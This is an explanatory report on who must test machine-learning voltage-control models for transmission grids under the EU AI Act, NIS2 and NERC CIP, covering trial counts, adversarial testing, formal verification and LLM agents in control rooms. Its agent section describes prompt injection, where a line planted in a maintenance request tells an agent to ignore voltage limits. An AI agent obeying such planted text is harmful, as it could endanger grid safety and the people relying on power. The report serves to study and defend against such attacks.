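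Until July 2026 the Act set no EU-wide fine for breaching these cooperation duties. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that officials in the European Parliament had provisionally agreed in March to make breaches punishable. The amended Act, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up version, now allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

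The fine applies to "providers and operators". In the Act, "operator" means a provider, deployer, product manufacturer, importer, distributor or authorised representative. A contractor that only produces training data is none of these, and a vendor that sells a bare model without the rest of an AI system arguably isn't either. The fine may therefore apply to the integrator but not to the companies whose information the integrator needs.

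### What the TSO owes as a deployer

As long as the integrator is the provider, the TSO is a deployer, and Article 26 does not require it to test the model. The TSO must follow the instructions for use, monitor the model's operation, keep the logs and assign competent people to oversee the model. If the TSO has reason to think that the model poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the model and inform the integrator and the market surveillance authority.

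The TSO must also ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. This duty offers little protection against false data injection, because the falsified readings look genuine.

The instructions for use can, however, create a duty to test. If the integrator's manual tells the TSO to run a set of altered readings through each retrained version, a TSO that skips this step breaches Article 26. For a TSO with a turnover of €5 billion, the maximum fine would be €150 million. If the manual doesn't include this step, the TSO has no duty under the Act to run the test. Integrators have mixed incentives, since a demanding manual moves work and blame to the customer but may also put customers off.

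### When retraining makes the TSO the provider

A TSO that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under Article 25(1). A modification is substantial if the original provider did not foresee or plan it in its conformity assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The TSO must then carry out a new conformity assessment, even if it uses the model only on its own grid.

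Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider fixed in advance. The instructions for use must list these changes, so a TSO can check whether they cover its retraining. For example, the integrator's documentation might allow retraining on the latest 24 months of data from the same grid, provided that the inputs and the permitted range of tap steps stay the same and the new version misses fewer than one in a thousand low voltages.

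| What the TSO does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Retrains within these limits | The integrator remains the provider |
| Puts a version into service that misses three in a thousand | The TSO becomes the provider, because the change is outside the plan and affects accuracy |
| Adds a weather feed from an outside supplier | The TSO probably becomes the provider, because the feed gives attackers a new way in |
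| Widens the range of tap steps | The TSO probably becomes the provider, because a wrong output can do more harm |
| Retrains although the documentation has no plan, with the same average accuracy | Unclear |

At first, it may often be unclear whether a change to a model is substantial. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) lists routine retraining on fresh data of the same kind among the ambiguous cases, because performance can shift slightly from one group of cases to another. As a rule of thumb in EU product law, a change is substantial if it takes the product outside the original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and so requires new protective measures.

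Schnurr also suggests borrowing the method in the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, which is to consider whether a software update enables new attack scenarios. Under that method, the TSO would have to test a retrained model before it could claim that the retraining was routine, because it could not know whether the model had become easier to attack unless it attacked the new version.

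Schnurr wants routine changes to stay outside the rules, so that companies aren't discouraged from improving their systems. But he suggests considering a periodic check on whether many small updates add up to a substantial one. The voltage model would go through 20 versions in five years, and the last could differ greatly from the one the integrator assessed even if each update was small.

The definition also applies to only one system at a time. Schnurr describes a hospital in which one program rates patients' risk and another uses that rating to set its alarm thresholds. A planned update to the rating can make the alarms worse although nobody has changed the alarm program. The voltage model depends on demand, wind and solar forecasts in the same way. If a forecast supplier retrains its model and the forecast errors change, the voltage model receives inputs unlike those it was trained on.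 The rules on modification require no new assessment, because nobody has modified the voltage model itself.

The parties may not know who the provider is. According to Schnurr, the Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider, so the integrator could keep sending updates for a model that the TSO has heavily changed. If the retraining stays within the plan, the integrator remains responsible for weights it may never have seen. It must monitor how its systems perform in use, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan. But the integrator will learn little about the new weights unless its contract obliges the TSO to send test results.

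A TSO that develops the model itself is both provider and deployer, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. The TSO sets the test thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results, with no customer to question them.

### What the first provider must hand over

When the TSO becomes the provider, the integrator loses that role for the modified system but must still cooperate. Article 25(2) originally required necessary information, reasonable technical access and other assistance. The July 2026 amendment specified what this includes:

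- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance;
- known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

This provision comes closest in the Act to giving a TSO a right to test another company's model. The duty to disclose covers only *known* failure modes, so an integrator that has never tested the model on altered readings has nothing to report about how it handles them. The right to technical access matters more because the TSO can use it to search for failures that the integrator never looked for.

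The initial provider owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The vendor of version A can therefore sell the model as a warning tool, declare it not high-risk and forbid high-risk use in the contract. A TSO that connects it to the tap changers anyway becomes the provider of version C and has no claim to the documentation under Article 25(2). The exception covers only systems that a later change makes high-risk, so an integrator that sold version C, which was high-risk from the start, cannot use it.

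A contract clause may not be enough on its own, because the Commission's draft guidelines also look at the vendor's sales material. Schnurr notes that the Act leaves open what form the restriction must take and whether the vendor must back it with technical safeguards. It is also unclear whether a vendor that has used the exception still owes help under Article 25(4). That article contains no such exception, and its wording seems to cover a vendor whose system the TSO has used in a high-risk one. But it works through a written agreement, which a vendor that has forbidden the use has little reason to sign.

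The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on these responsibilities and on substantial modification. A Commission notice in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* scheduled both for 2026.

### Rules that bind only the operator

Under NIS2 and the German rules that implement it, the grid's supervisory authority deals with the TSO. If the EMS contains a poisoned model, the TSO has to explain why its security measures, including its supplier checks, were appropriate. It can pass the cost on only through its contracts. A large TSO is an important customer and can probably insist on audit rights and test results. A municipal utility that buys a standard product will usually have to accept the vendor's terms, although it has a similar duty to manage supplier risks.

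The CIP standards also bind only the utility, but they require less of it. A note in CIP-013, the standard on supplier risks, excludes the actual contract terms and the vendor's performance from the requirement. If a vendor promises to disclose weaknesses and then doesn't, the utility has not violated CIP-013. In Europe, a TSO that relied on the same promise might still have to justify not checking.

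| Rules | Who has the duty | What they must test | Who checks | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, provider | The integrator, or the TSO after a substantial modification or in-house development | Performance against thresholds the provider sets, and compliance with the rule on tampering | The provider itself, then possibly the market surveillance authority | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
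| AI Act, deployer | The TSO | Nothing, unless the instructions require it | Market surveillance authority | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| NIS2 | The TSO | Whether its security measures work | National supervisor | At least €10 million or 2% of turnover |
| EU electricity code | Companies that authorities notify | Products against the buyer's security specifications, for critical-impact entities | Independent auditor or national scheme, for critical-impact entities | Set by each member state |
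| German IT security catalogue | The grid operator | Whether its security management works | Certification auditor and Network Agency | For cybersecurity breaches, as under NIS2 |
| NERC CIP | The registered entity | Security controls after a recorded change | Regional organisations and NERC | More than $1 million per violation per day |

Only the AI Act's duties for providers directly concern what the model does, and providers assess their own compliance with those duties. Outside auditors work mainly under the cybersecurity rules.

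An authority reviews a grid model before it enters service in only a few situations. One is a trial in real-world conditions, for which Article 60 requires a test plan and oversight by the market surveillance authority. Another is an emergency, when Article 46 lets the authority approve a system for a limited period before the provider has finished its conformity assessment, for instance to protect key infrastructure. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the requirements. A model that a TSO needs urgently could therefore receive an official review that a model bought in the ordinary way would not.

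### Who pays after a failure?

The AI Act does not create a right to compensation. As the Florence School of Regulation explains, the EU instead extended its Product Liability Directive to software and AI. The new directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, an injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

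Suppose falsified readings lead version C to black out a region, and a patient at home dies because their ventilator stops. The family could sue both the integrator and the vendor, since the directive covers manufacturers of defective components. So a vendor that escapes the AI Act's fine for failing to cooperate can still face a claim for damages. The attacker's part in the blackout does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the family. To decide whether the model was defective, a court considers safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses.

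The manufacturer can argue that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, where national law allows this defence. This would be difficult to argue for adversarial examples, because researchers published such attacks on grid-related models in 2018. The manufacturer has a better argument, and may not be liable, if the defect arose when the TSO retrained the model outside the manufacturer's control. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer, but it is less clear whether this applies to a TSO that uses the modified model only on its own grid.

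The directive does not cover companies' losses from a blackout. Only individuals can claim, and not for property used exclusively for professional purposes. If version C destroys one of the TSO's transformers, the TSO has to rely on its contract with the integrator or on national liability law, which the EU has not harmonised. The same applies to a factory that loses a day's production. Claimants under national law often have to prove fault, and software contracts often cap what the supplier pays.

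A second Commission proposal, the 2022 AI liability directive, would have helped with claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a breach of duty had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. A company that wants to show that the voltage model failed because nobody had tested it on altered readings must now rely on its national courts' rules of evidence. The test records that the AI Act requires could still matter in such a case, if the claimant can obtain them.

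### Vendor, operator or outside body?

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* allocates duties according to four principles: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. The paper is about general-purpose models, but its principles also help with the voltage model, where they point to different companies.

The vendor is better able to test the model because it knows the model's architecture and original training data, and can develop attacks with full access. It can also spread the cost across its customers. If a set of attack tests costs €300,000 to develop and the vendor has 20 customers, each pays €15,000, whereas 20 utilities working separately would spend €6 million in total. But the vendor wants its product to pass, and its tests cover the weights it delivered, not the ones the TSO uses after the first retraining.

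The transmission system operator (TSO) should arguably have the duty to test because it controls the model. It decides when to retrain, which inputs to connect and whether to adopt a new version. It also knows which meters an intruder could reach, benefits from the model and deals with the blackout if the model fails. The main objection is that many operators lack the staff to test a neural network by attacking it and cannot see how the vendor trained it. They may also retrain less often if testing is expensive.

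An outside body would be more independent and could compare products from several vendors. It could also notice that 20 small utilities depend on the same model, which no single utility could see. But its certificate would be out of date once the model was retrained. If each assessment took two months and the TSO retrained four times a year, the assessors would spend eight months a year on one model at one company. Outside assessment therefore makes more sense for things that stay the same when the model is retrained, such as the limit on tap steps, the test procedure and the vendor's control of its training data.

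CERRE warns that suppliers may stop offering their products to high-risk providers if the duty to share information seems uncertain or excessive. Its paper appeared in a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com, some of which could face such duties. The warning is plausible for a cloud company with only a few grid customers, but less so for the vendor of a voltage model, whose customers are nearly all grid operators.

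Schnurr argues in *Rules for high risk AI systems under the AI Act* that responsibility should fall on the actors best placed to manage risk. In this chain, that suggests that the vendor would attack the original network and pass on its test cases, the TSO would run them on every retrained version before using it, and an outside body would check the procedure and a sample of the results. The integrator could put the test cases in the instructions for use, and Article 26 would then require the TSO to run them, but nothing in the Act clearly obliges the integrator to include them.

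## What tests could show that a model is robust enough?

Before a TSO lets version C move tap changers, it needs evidence about ordinary errors, unfamiliar grid conditions and attackers, and no single test covers all of these. In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, including the German BSI, advise operators to start on equipment built for testing. Operators should then move to realistic systems that control nothing, and test in live operation only after that. For version C, the sequence could look like this:

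| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | The error rate in conditions like those in the archive | Behaviour in rare outages or under attack |
| Simulated faults | Behaviour in outages the archive lacks | Faults nobody simulated |
| Replay of past disturbances | Whether a warning would have come in time, despite noisy and missing readings | The effect of the model's own tap movements |
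| Adversarial testing | How much harm an attacker with a stated level of access can do | What a stronger attack would do |
| Formal verification | That no input in a defined range produces a defined bad output | Whether the inputs are true |
| Shadow operation | The false alarm rate on live data | Rare events and the results of acting |
| Staged handover with a fallback controller | The effect of real commands within tight limits | Larger actions and untried attacks |

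### Archive, simulator and replay

Held-out data are records that the vendor keeps out of the training set. The vendor should hold out whole weeks, not random minutes. The state of the grid at 10.01 is almost the same as at 10.02, so if a model trains on one minute, the other is hardly new data for testing it.

High accuracy can mean little when most of the grid states in a test set belong to one class. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, trained a network to sort the states of a 14-bus grid into safe and unsafe. It was right in 99.8 per cent of test cases, but a program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 99.0 per cent. Only 15 of the 1,500 test states were safe, and the network misjudged three of them. On a harder task with 162 buses, their network was right in 90.5 per cent of cases and labelled 609 of 13,944 unsafe states as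 safe. A transmission system operator should therefore ask separately how many dangerous voltages the model misses and how often it gives a false alarm.

Simulation can supply the outages that the archive lacks, and it takes little compute for small grids. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis needed 0.22 seconds on a laptop to check one state of the 14-bus grid by conventional means, including line outages, so 30,000 states would take less than two hours. A national grid would take far longer. The tester also decides which faults to simulate, and if the vendor uses the same simulator for the training data and the test, a mistake in it affects both.

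Replaying a real disturbance includes problems that simulators tend to leave out, such as late readings, wrong breaker positions and operators busy with something else. Replay works well for version A, because a warning on a test computer changes nothing in the recording. It works less well for version C. Suppose the model moves a tap changer at 12.05 that the operators left alone. After that, the recorded voltages no longer describe the grid the model is controlling, so the tester has to continue with a simulation.

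### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a model fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean trials, the tester sets this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

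p ≈ 3 / n

If a model completes n test trials without a failure, its true failure rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, no higher than about 3/n. To show that a model fails in at most 1 case in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the number needed to about 47,000.

Whether an error rate of 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on what counts as a trial. The voltage model runs every minute, or 525,600 times a year, so if each run is a trial, this rate would allow about 53 wrong outputs a year. Showing that the model makes at most one a year would take almost 1.6 million trials without an error.

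The number of dangerous events is a tighter constraint. If the vendor promises that the model misses fewer than one in a thousand cases in which a voltage leaves its range, the tester needs 3,000 such cases. A grid that produces 50 a year would take 60 years to supply them, but the TSO retrains the model every three months. Most of the cases must therefore come from simulation, so the bound holds only for the mix of faults the tester simulated.

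The trials must also be independent, which grid data rarely are. One stormy afternoon yields 300 one-minute trials that all depend on the same weather. Chung and Zhang ran their learned voltage controller for 50 simulated days of 24 hourly steps. For a controller with no violations in 1,200 independent steps, the formula gives a failure rate below 0.25 per cent per step. But the steps within a day are linked, so the trials should be counted in days, and 50 days without a violation imply only that fewer than about 6 per cent of days go wrong. Even that figure is optimistic, because the researchers built the test days by randomly scaling just three load profiles.

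The bound applies to the weights the tester examined, so new weights need new trials. If engineers keep adjusting a model until it passes the same 30,000 cases, its results on those cases no longer show how it handles others.

### Why the count says nothing about an attacker

Suppose a model errs on one in a million of the inputs it could receive. A test on 30,000 random inputs will find no errors 97 per cent of the time, and the tester can then correctly report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. But an attacker with a copy of the model can search for an input that causes an error, and needs only one. The model may then fail every time the attacker wants it to, even though it rarely fails on random inputs.

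Deliberate attacks also make the usual way of ranking risks less reliable. CISA quotes a definition from NIST, the US standards institute, under which risk combines an event's probability with the size of its consequences. A failure that almost never happens by chance looks like a small risk, but it becomes much more likely when someone tries to cause it.

Counting failures can still help if each trial is a whole attack. The tester draws 3,000 grid states at random and might spend ten minutes on each trying to make the model issue a harmful command. If no attempt succeeds, this attack works in at most about 0.1 per cent of states. The figure covers only the attack the tester used. Chung and Zhang's controller, which was trained against a weaker attack, still failed under a stronger one. The weaker attack changes every reading once, in the direction that looks most harmful, while the stronger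 one takes 20 smaller steps and recalculates the direction after each.

The results also show how a tester can pick the wrong attack. Each controller's score combined voltage, energy losses and equipment use. Against a controller with no defence, the weaker attack lowered this score more, but the stronger one caused about 1.8 times as many voltage violations. A tester who chose attacks by their effect on the score would have kept the less dangerous one. For version C, the measure should be voltages out of range and harmful tap steps.

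The attack should also stay within physical limits, or the test will find failures that cannot happen. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis searched for the highest wind output that their neural network would classify as safe, and the search set all load and all other generation to zero. In that state, one generator would have had to absorb the wind farm's entire output. When they required generation to equal load, the results became much more accurate. Such a rule still allows false data injection and excludes only inputs that the grid's own checks would probably catch.

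A usable test specification would therefore state the attacker's access, the forbidden outcome and the effort the tester must make. For version C, the requirement could be that an attacker must not be able to push any bus out of its voltage range, even with a copy of the weights and control of all readings from any three substations, kept consistent with the grid equations. Choosing three substations instead of ten is a security judgement that the TSO is better placed to make than the vendor.

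### Proving that no bad input exists

Formal verification proves that a given range contains no bad input, rather than searching for one. This is possible because many neural networks are built from simple parts, such as a common type of neuron that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a network's score for "safe" minus its score for "unsafe" is 3 − 2 × max(0, x), where x is a load reading between 0.6 and 1.2. The lowest possible value, at x = 1.2, is 3 − 2.4 = 0.6, which is above zero, so no reading in that range can change the verdict to "unsafe".

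A real network has hundreds of neurons, each of which can be on or off. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis represented each neuron's state by a variable that is 0 or 1 and gave an optimisation program this task:

minimise y₁ − y₂, subject to |xᵢ − rᵢ| ≤ ε for every input i

Here y₁ and y₂ are the network's scores for "safe" and "unsafe", r is a known safe state and ε is the largest change allowed in any input. If the minimum is above zero, no change up to that size can flip the network's classification. If it is below zero, the program returns an input that flips it. The tester then checks that input by ordinary simulation, because the change may have made the grid unsafe, in which case the network is right.

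For a 162-bus grid, the neural network had 17 inputs and four layers of 100 neurons. The program found no answer within 50 minutes. After 80 per cent of the weights were set to zero and the network was retrained, the program took 22 seconds, and the network was slightly more accurate on the test data. For more than 99 per cent of the test states, no change of up to 1 per cent in the inputs could alter the classification. With changes of up to 10 per cent, 129 of 3,000 states had an input that wrongly changed the classification.

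Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, extended the approach to neural networks that calculate the cheapest workable output for each power plant, on grids of up to 300 buses. The proven worst case was up to ten times as bad as the worst found by conventional testing. The worst errors were at the edges of the training range, so a vendor can reduce them by training on a wider range of conditions than it promises to cover.

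Exact proofs become slow as neural networks grow, a problem *E-Globe* (2026) still describes. Many newer tools instead calculate a cautious upper bound on the error. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) shows how to rewrite grid problems, including the power network equations, so these tools can process them.

In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) worked with grids of up to 793 buses, using neural networks with three layers of up to 250 neurons each. The largest neural network predicts the voltage at every bus and is about 60,000 times as fast as the conventional calculation. The researchers trained one version normally and another with a penalty on the proven worst case.

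| 793-bus voltage network | Normal training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Largest voltage violation in 5,000 test cases, as a multiple of nominal | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Proven upper limit on the violation | 53.0 | 0.35 |
| Match with active power demand at individual buses | 89.5% | 84.9% |
| Match with reactive power demand at individual buses | 81.7% | 72.0% |
| Training time | 19.9 hours | 28.3 hours |

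The normally trained network looks better on the test cases, but its proven error limit of 53 times nominal voltage is too loose to rule out an enormous error. The true worst case lies somewhere between the error found and the limit proven. The penalty narrowed that gap enormously but clearly reduced accuracy. Giraud and colleagues concede that 0.35 may still be too high for wide use, and an operator would agree, since the usual margin in such simulations is 0.05. Results were better on small grids. On 57 buses, they proved that the penalised network never overloads a line, and the match with active demand fell only from 98.7 to 98.4 per cent.

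These guarantees hold for loads between 60 and 100 per cent of their nominal values, and for the grid layout used in training. The voltage model also has to cope with the loss of any single element, so its tester would need a proof for each outage. The proofs cover single decisions, but version C makes a series of decisions in which each tap movement changes the next input. Giraud and colleagues leave for future work the limits that link successive time steps. Guarantees are even harder to obtain for fast grid dynamics. In *Closing the Loop* (2022), a dynamic model of the North Sea Wind Power Hub was too complex for worst-case guarantees across its whole operating range.

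Nor does a proof protect against false data injection, because it covers the model and not the truth of its inputs.

### What defences cost

Of the possible defences, adversarial training has the best measurements.

| Work | Result under attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 9 buses | Wrongly flipped verdicts for input changes of up to 10 per cent fell from 2.9 to 0.9 per cent of test states | None; ordinary accuracy rose from 97.8 to 99.5 per cent |
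| Li and colleagues, 39 buses | 95.43 per cent correct on average, against 99.91 per cent without an attack | Less than 5 percentage points of accuracy |
| Chung and Zhang, 123 buses | No voltage violations under either attack | More switching: 8.69 device operations an hour under the weaker attack, 6.24 under the stronger |

The controller's score on untampered data improved slightly, from −7.11 to −6.73. Training on difficult cases may have taught it more about the grid. But all the tests used methods the developers already knew, and the drop in accuracy from 99.91 per cent in normal times to 95.43 per cent under attack would matter in practice. If the voltage model had these error rates and ran every minute, it would make about one error a day in normal times and 66 a day under attack.

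A separate defence is to check the model's inputs. The check can compare the state estimate with a reading from a meter that does not feed the estimator, such as a local voltage meter at the transformer. It will also reject some genuine inputs. If it rejects 1 per cent of them, the model loses about 14 of its 1,440 runs a day, and the fallback controller has to take over each time. A looser check interrupts the model less often but lets larger falsifications through.

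Limits on a model's actions don't depend on recognising an attack. In Chung and Zhang's simulation, one tap step changes the voltage by 0.625 per cent of nominal, and a tap changer can move 16 steps either way, or 10 per cent. If a separate program keeps the model within two steps of the position that a conventional rule would choose, the model's error can add at most 1.25 per cent at that transformer. The drawback is that when the grid needs a position four steps from the rule's choice, the model can supply only two and the operator must order the rest.

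Such a limit restricts commands but doesn't directly control their consequences. Giraud and colleagues point out that software can simply clamp a generator's setpoint to its permitted range, but voltages and line flows depend on the physics of the whole grid. Twenty transformers that each move two steps the wrong way could still do serious damage, so the limit should also cover their combined movement. The limit should run on a different machine from the model, since an intruder on the model's server could otherwise switch it off.

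### From shadow operation to real commands

In shadow operation the TSO runs the model on live data without connecting its output. Three months give about 130,000 runs but perhaps a dozen dangerous voltages, so this stage tests false alarms well but provides little evidence about missed warnings. If only 0.1 per cent of runs raise a false alarm, the model produces about 525 false alarms a year, or ten for every real event if there are 50 a year. CISA advises operators to compare false alarms with real events in this way, because even a low error rate can produce more alarms than a control room can handle.

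The TSO can then give the model control of one transformer, limited to one step, with the conventional rule ready to take over. If the model stays within agreed thresholds, the TSO can extend the limits. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists the ability to take manual control among operators' demands for any new tool. It also notes that some high-impact tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform them in a career. If version C handles voltage for years, manual voltage control could become one of those tasks, so the TSO should regularly switch the model off and have operators control voltage themselves.

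The fallback rule also needs testing. An attacker could send implausible readings to trigger it, then exploit the handover. If the rule uses the same falsified state estimate as the model, switching to it does not protect against the false data.

### What official guidance leaves open

CISA and its partners cover much of this sequence. They advise operators to define thresholds for returning to non-AI control, log inputs and outputs, test AI systems regularly by attacking them, and include adversarial inputs and data poisoning in their threat models. They also advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a person involved, which counts against version C in its pure form.

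The guidance sets no sample size, attack strength or pass mark for testing a model. In its worked example, a fictional operator wants a tool that predicts generator failures to cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent, while using at most 80 per cent of the network's bandwidth. The operator's only requirement on errors is that false alarms be "rare", and it sets no figure for resistance to tampering. The guidance also recommends continuously updating models with new data, without specifying which tests an operator must repeat after each update.

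NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A TSO could use these categories to write its test specification, but they don't define how much resistance to attack is enough for a model controlling a tap changer.

In NERC's *New Technology Enablement and Field Testing* (2024), a subcommittee of industry experts argues that laboratory tests must at some point be followed by limited trials on the live grid. NERC's rules allow field tests, with exemptions from its standards if necessary, but only as part of a project to write or change a standard. A North American utility must therefore know what is wrong with the standards before it can test the technology that might reveal the problem. The subcommittee proposes regional trials outside that process, called RETINA, and mentions machine learning as a candidate. Each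 trial would define its duration, goals and number of volunteers. The proposal is a concept and has no test criteria for models, so two regions could test the same voltage model and get results that can't be compared.

Comparable results would also require shared test data. One TSO's archive holds few disturbances, and a vendor cannot judge from it how its model would perform on other grids. An EU framework for exchanging grid data, proposed in July 2026, could provide more test data if it covers disturbance records, including the faulty readings that companies normally remove, and if vendors and testers get access. Wider access would carry a security risk, because the records could reveal a grid's layout to an attacker. An outside body could reduce this risk by holding the records itself and running vendors' models on them. Vendors would then not see the test cases, so they could not tune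 their models to pass them.

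## Do the rules hold when the component is a general-purpose model or an agent?

The tests described so far suit a model with one task and a fixed list of numerical inputs. A large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text, has neither, and can answer questions, write code and summarise documents on almost any subject. An agent is a language model that plans its own steps towards a goal and is connected to tools such as a database or a grid simulator. NIS2 and KRITIS law cover such software like any other that a grid operator depends on. But the AI Act's strictest duties depend on a system's purpose, and the CIP standards depend on how quickly a failure harms the grid, both of which are harder to establish for an agent.

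### What changes

Suppose the TSO adds an agent to its control room. The agent reads alarms, operators' notes and maintenance requests, runs the voltage model and the full simulation, and proposes tap movements in plain language. If the TSO also lets the agent send commands, the agent becomes a form of version C with far more varied inputs.

The vendor of the voltage model can describe its task in one sentence and test the model on it, but an operator can type any question into the agent, including ones nobody tested.

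Some of the agent's inputs are text from outside the company. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so it may follow instructions that appear in the data, a problem known as prompt injection. An attacker could add a line to a power plant's maintenance request telling the agent to ignore the voltage limits at a certain substation. The residual check cannot detect this because it tests whether measurements are consistent with physics, and there is no equivalent test for text. An attacker might have to alter about half the grid's voltage readings to deceive the voltage model, but could reach the agent with the account of just one company that files requests.

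The TSO also has less control over the model itself. It chooses when to retrain the voltage model, but a language model's supplier can replace that model remotely. Many language models run only in their developers' data centres, so grid data leave the control centre and the agent stops working if the connection fails.

### What grid operators have tried

The California ISO, which runs most of California's grid and oversees reliability across much of the western United States, uses agents to review companies' requests to take equipment out of service. It receives more than 700 of these outage requests a day, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time, or more than three minutes each. Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that agents from his company, OATI, now analyse more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, or about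 one second each.

Reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision. The system was still a pilot in July 2025, when Energy Central's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reported that a full rollout depended on shortening reviews without reducing reliability. Khuhro gives no figures for the problems the agents missed. The requests could also be used for prompt injection because the outage system contains unstructured text, according to the American Public Power Association.

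Other projects give language models similar roles. EPRI (2026), the US electricity industry's research institute, has built aLLarMa, which answers questions about alarms. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) presents eGridGPT, a national laboratory's assistant for control rooms that can face 1,000 alarms an hour. In Europe, *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes pypowsybl-mcp, a connector that lets agents run simulations for TSOs' grid studies. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) describes an agent for distribution companies. National Grid, a British and American utility, has its own platform, GridGPT, described in Utility Analytics Week's *Building a Utility-Native AI Platform with National Grid's GridGPT* (2026).

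| System | What it works with | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California ISO's agents | Outage requests, procedures, past outages | Write reports, answer questions, raise alerts |
| aLLarMa | Live and archived alarms, operational data | Answers questions |
| eGridGPT | Alarms, simulations, operating data | Interprets data, recommends |
| pypowsybl-mcp | Grid simulation software | Lets an agent run simulations |
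| Enline's agent | Distribution control-room software | Runs studies, briefs operators |
| GridGPT | Engineering databases, operational systems | Analyses data, summarises documents |

All of these tasks involve reading, calculating or advising, so they correspond to versions A and B. Some of the California ISO's agents come closest to acting independently, because they start their analysis when an event occurs rather than when someone asks a question.

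### How agents perform on grid tasks

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find the most dangerous double outages on a simulated 39-bus grid. The grid has 46 lines and transformers that can fail, which makes 1,035 possible pairs. An agent could check only 80 pairs with an exact calculation and then had to submit the 20 it considered worst. A hidden program calculated all 1,035 and scored the answers. The paper repeated the test on eight variants of the grid with different loads and power plant outputs.

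| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs found and submitted | Severity of the worst pair checked, relative to the true worst |
|---|---|---|
| Check the pairs with the most heavily loaded lines first | 51.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.0% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8.1% | 90.3% |
| Random choice | 7.9% | 93.2% |
| Command-R | 1.9% | 95.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.3% | 83.0% |

A simple rule beat every language model, although the agents had a tool that ranked the pairs by line loading and could have used the same rule. GPT-5.5's results varied widely between the eight variants. Command-R checked 13 per cent of the worst pairs but formally submitted its answer in only one of eight runs. None of the language models tried the tool for shifting production between power plants to reduce overloads.

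The test used the simplified DC model, without voltage limits or tap changers, so it provides little evidence about voltage control. Developers have since released stronger models, which may score much better. The finding that seems most likely to last is that an agent with a correct tool can still produce a poor study, because the agent chooses which cases to check.

*PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that required them to find documents, extract evidence and use tools, with each step depending on earlier ones. The best model reached 74.2 per cent joint accuracy, and performance varied between the stages.

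A common answer is to check every proposal with conventional physics software, which *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls a central design principle for power-system agents. The check would catch a tap movement that breaks a voltage limit, but it would miss a dangerous outage that the agent never checked, and it would approve a harmful tap movement if the state estimate were wrong.

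### What the AI Act requires of the model's developer

Since August 2025, Chapter V of the AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and are built into other companies' products. Article 53 requires developers to document their models and give those companies enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limits. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them adversarially, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attacks. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this class.

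These tests concern very large-scale dangers, such as a model helping criminals interfere with infrastructure. Chapter V does not require anyone to test whether the model misreads a maintenance request in a particular control room. The provider of the finished system must test for that, but only if the system is high-risk.

### An open-ended system's intended purpose

A general assistant sold for office work has no high-risk purpose, because the provider determines a system's intended purpose. If the TSO connects the assistant to the EMS and configures it to control voltage, the TSO becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1), which expressly includes general-purpose systems.

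The legal position is less clear if nobody makes that decision. Suppose an operator pastes the current voltages into the office assistant and asks which transformer to adjust. The assistant briefly does the work of version B, but the TSO has not modified it. The duty to follow the provider's instructions applies only to deployers of high-risk systems, so it probably doesn't cover this case either. The TSO would have to prevent such use through its own security rules, which NIS2 gives it a reason to have.

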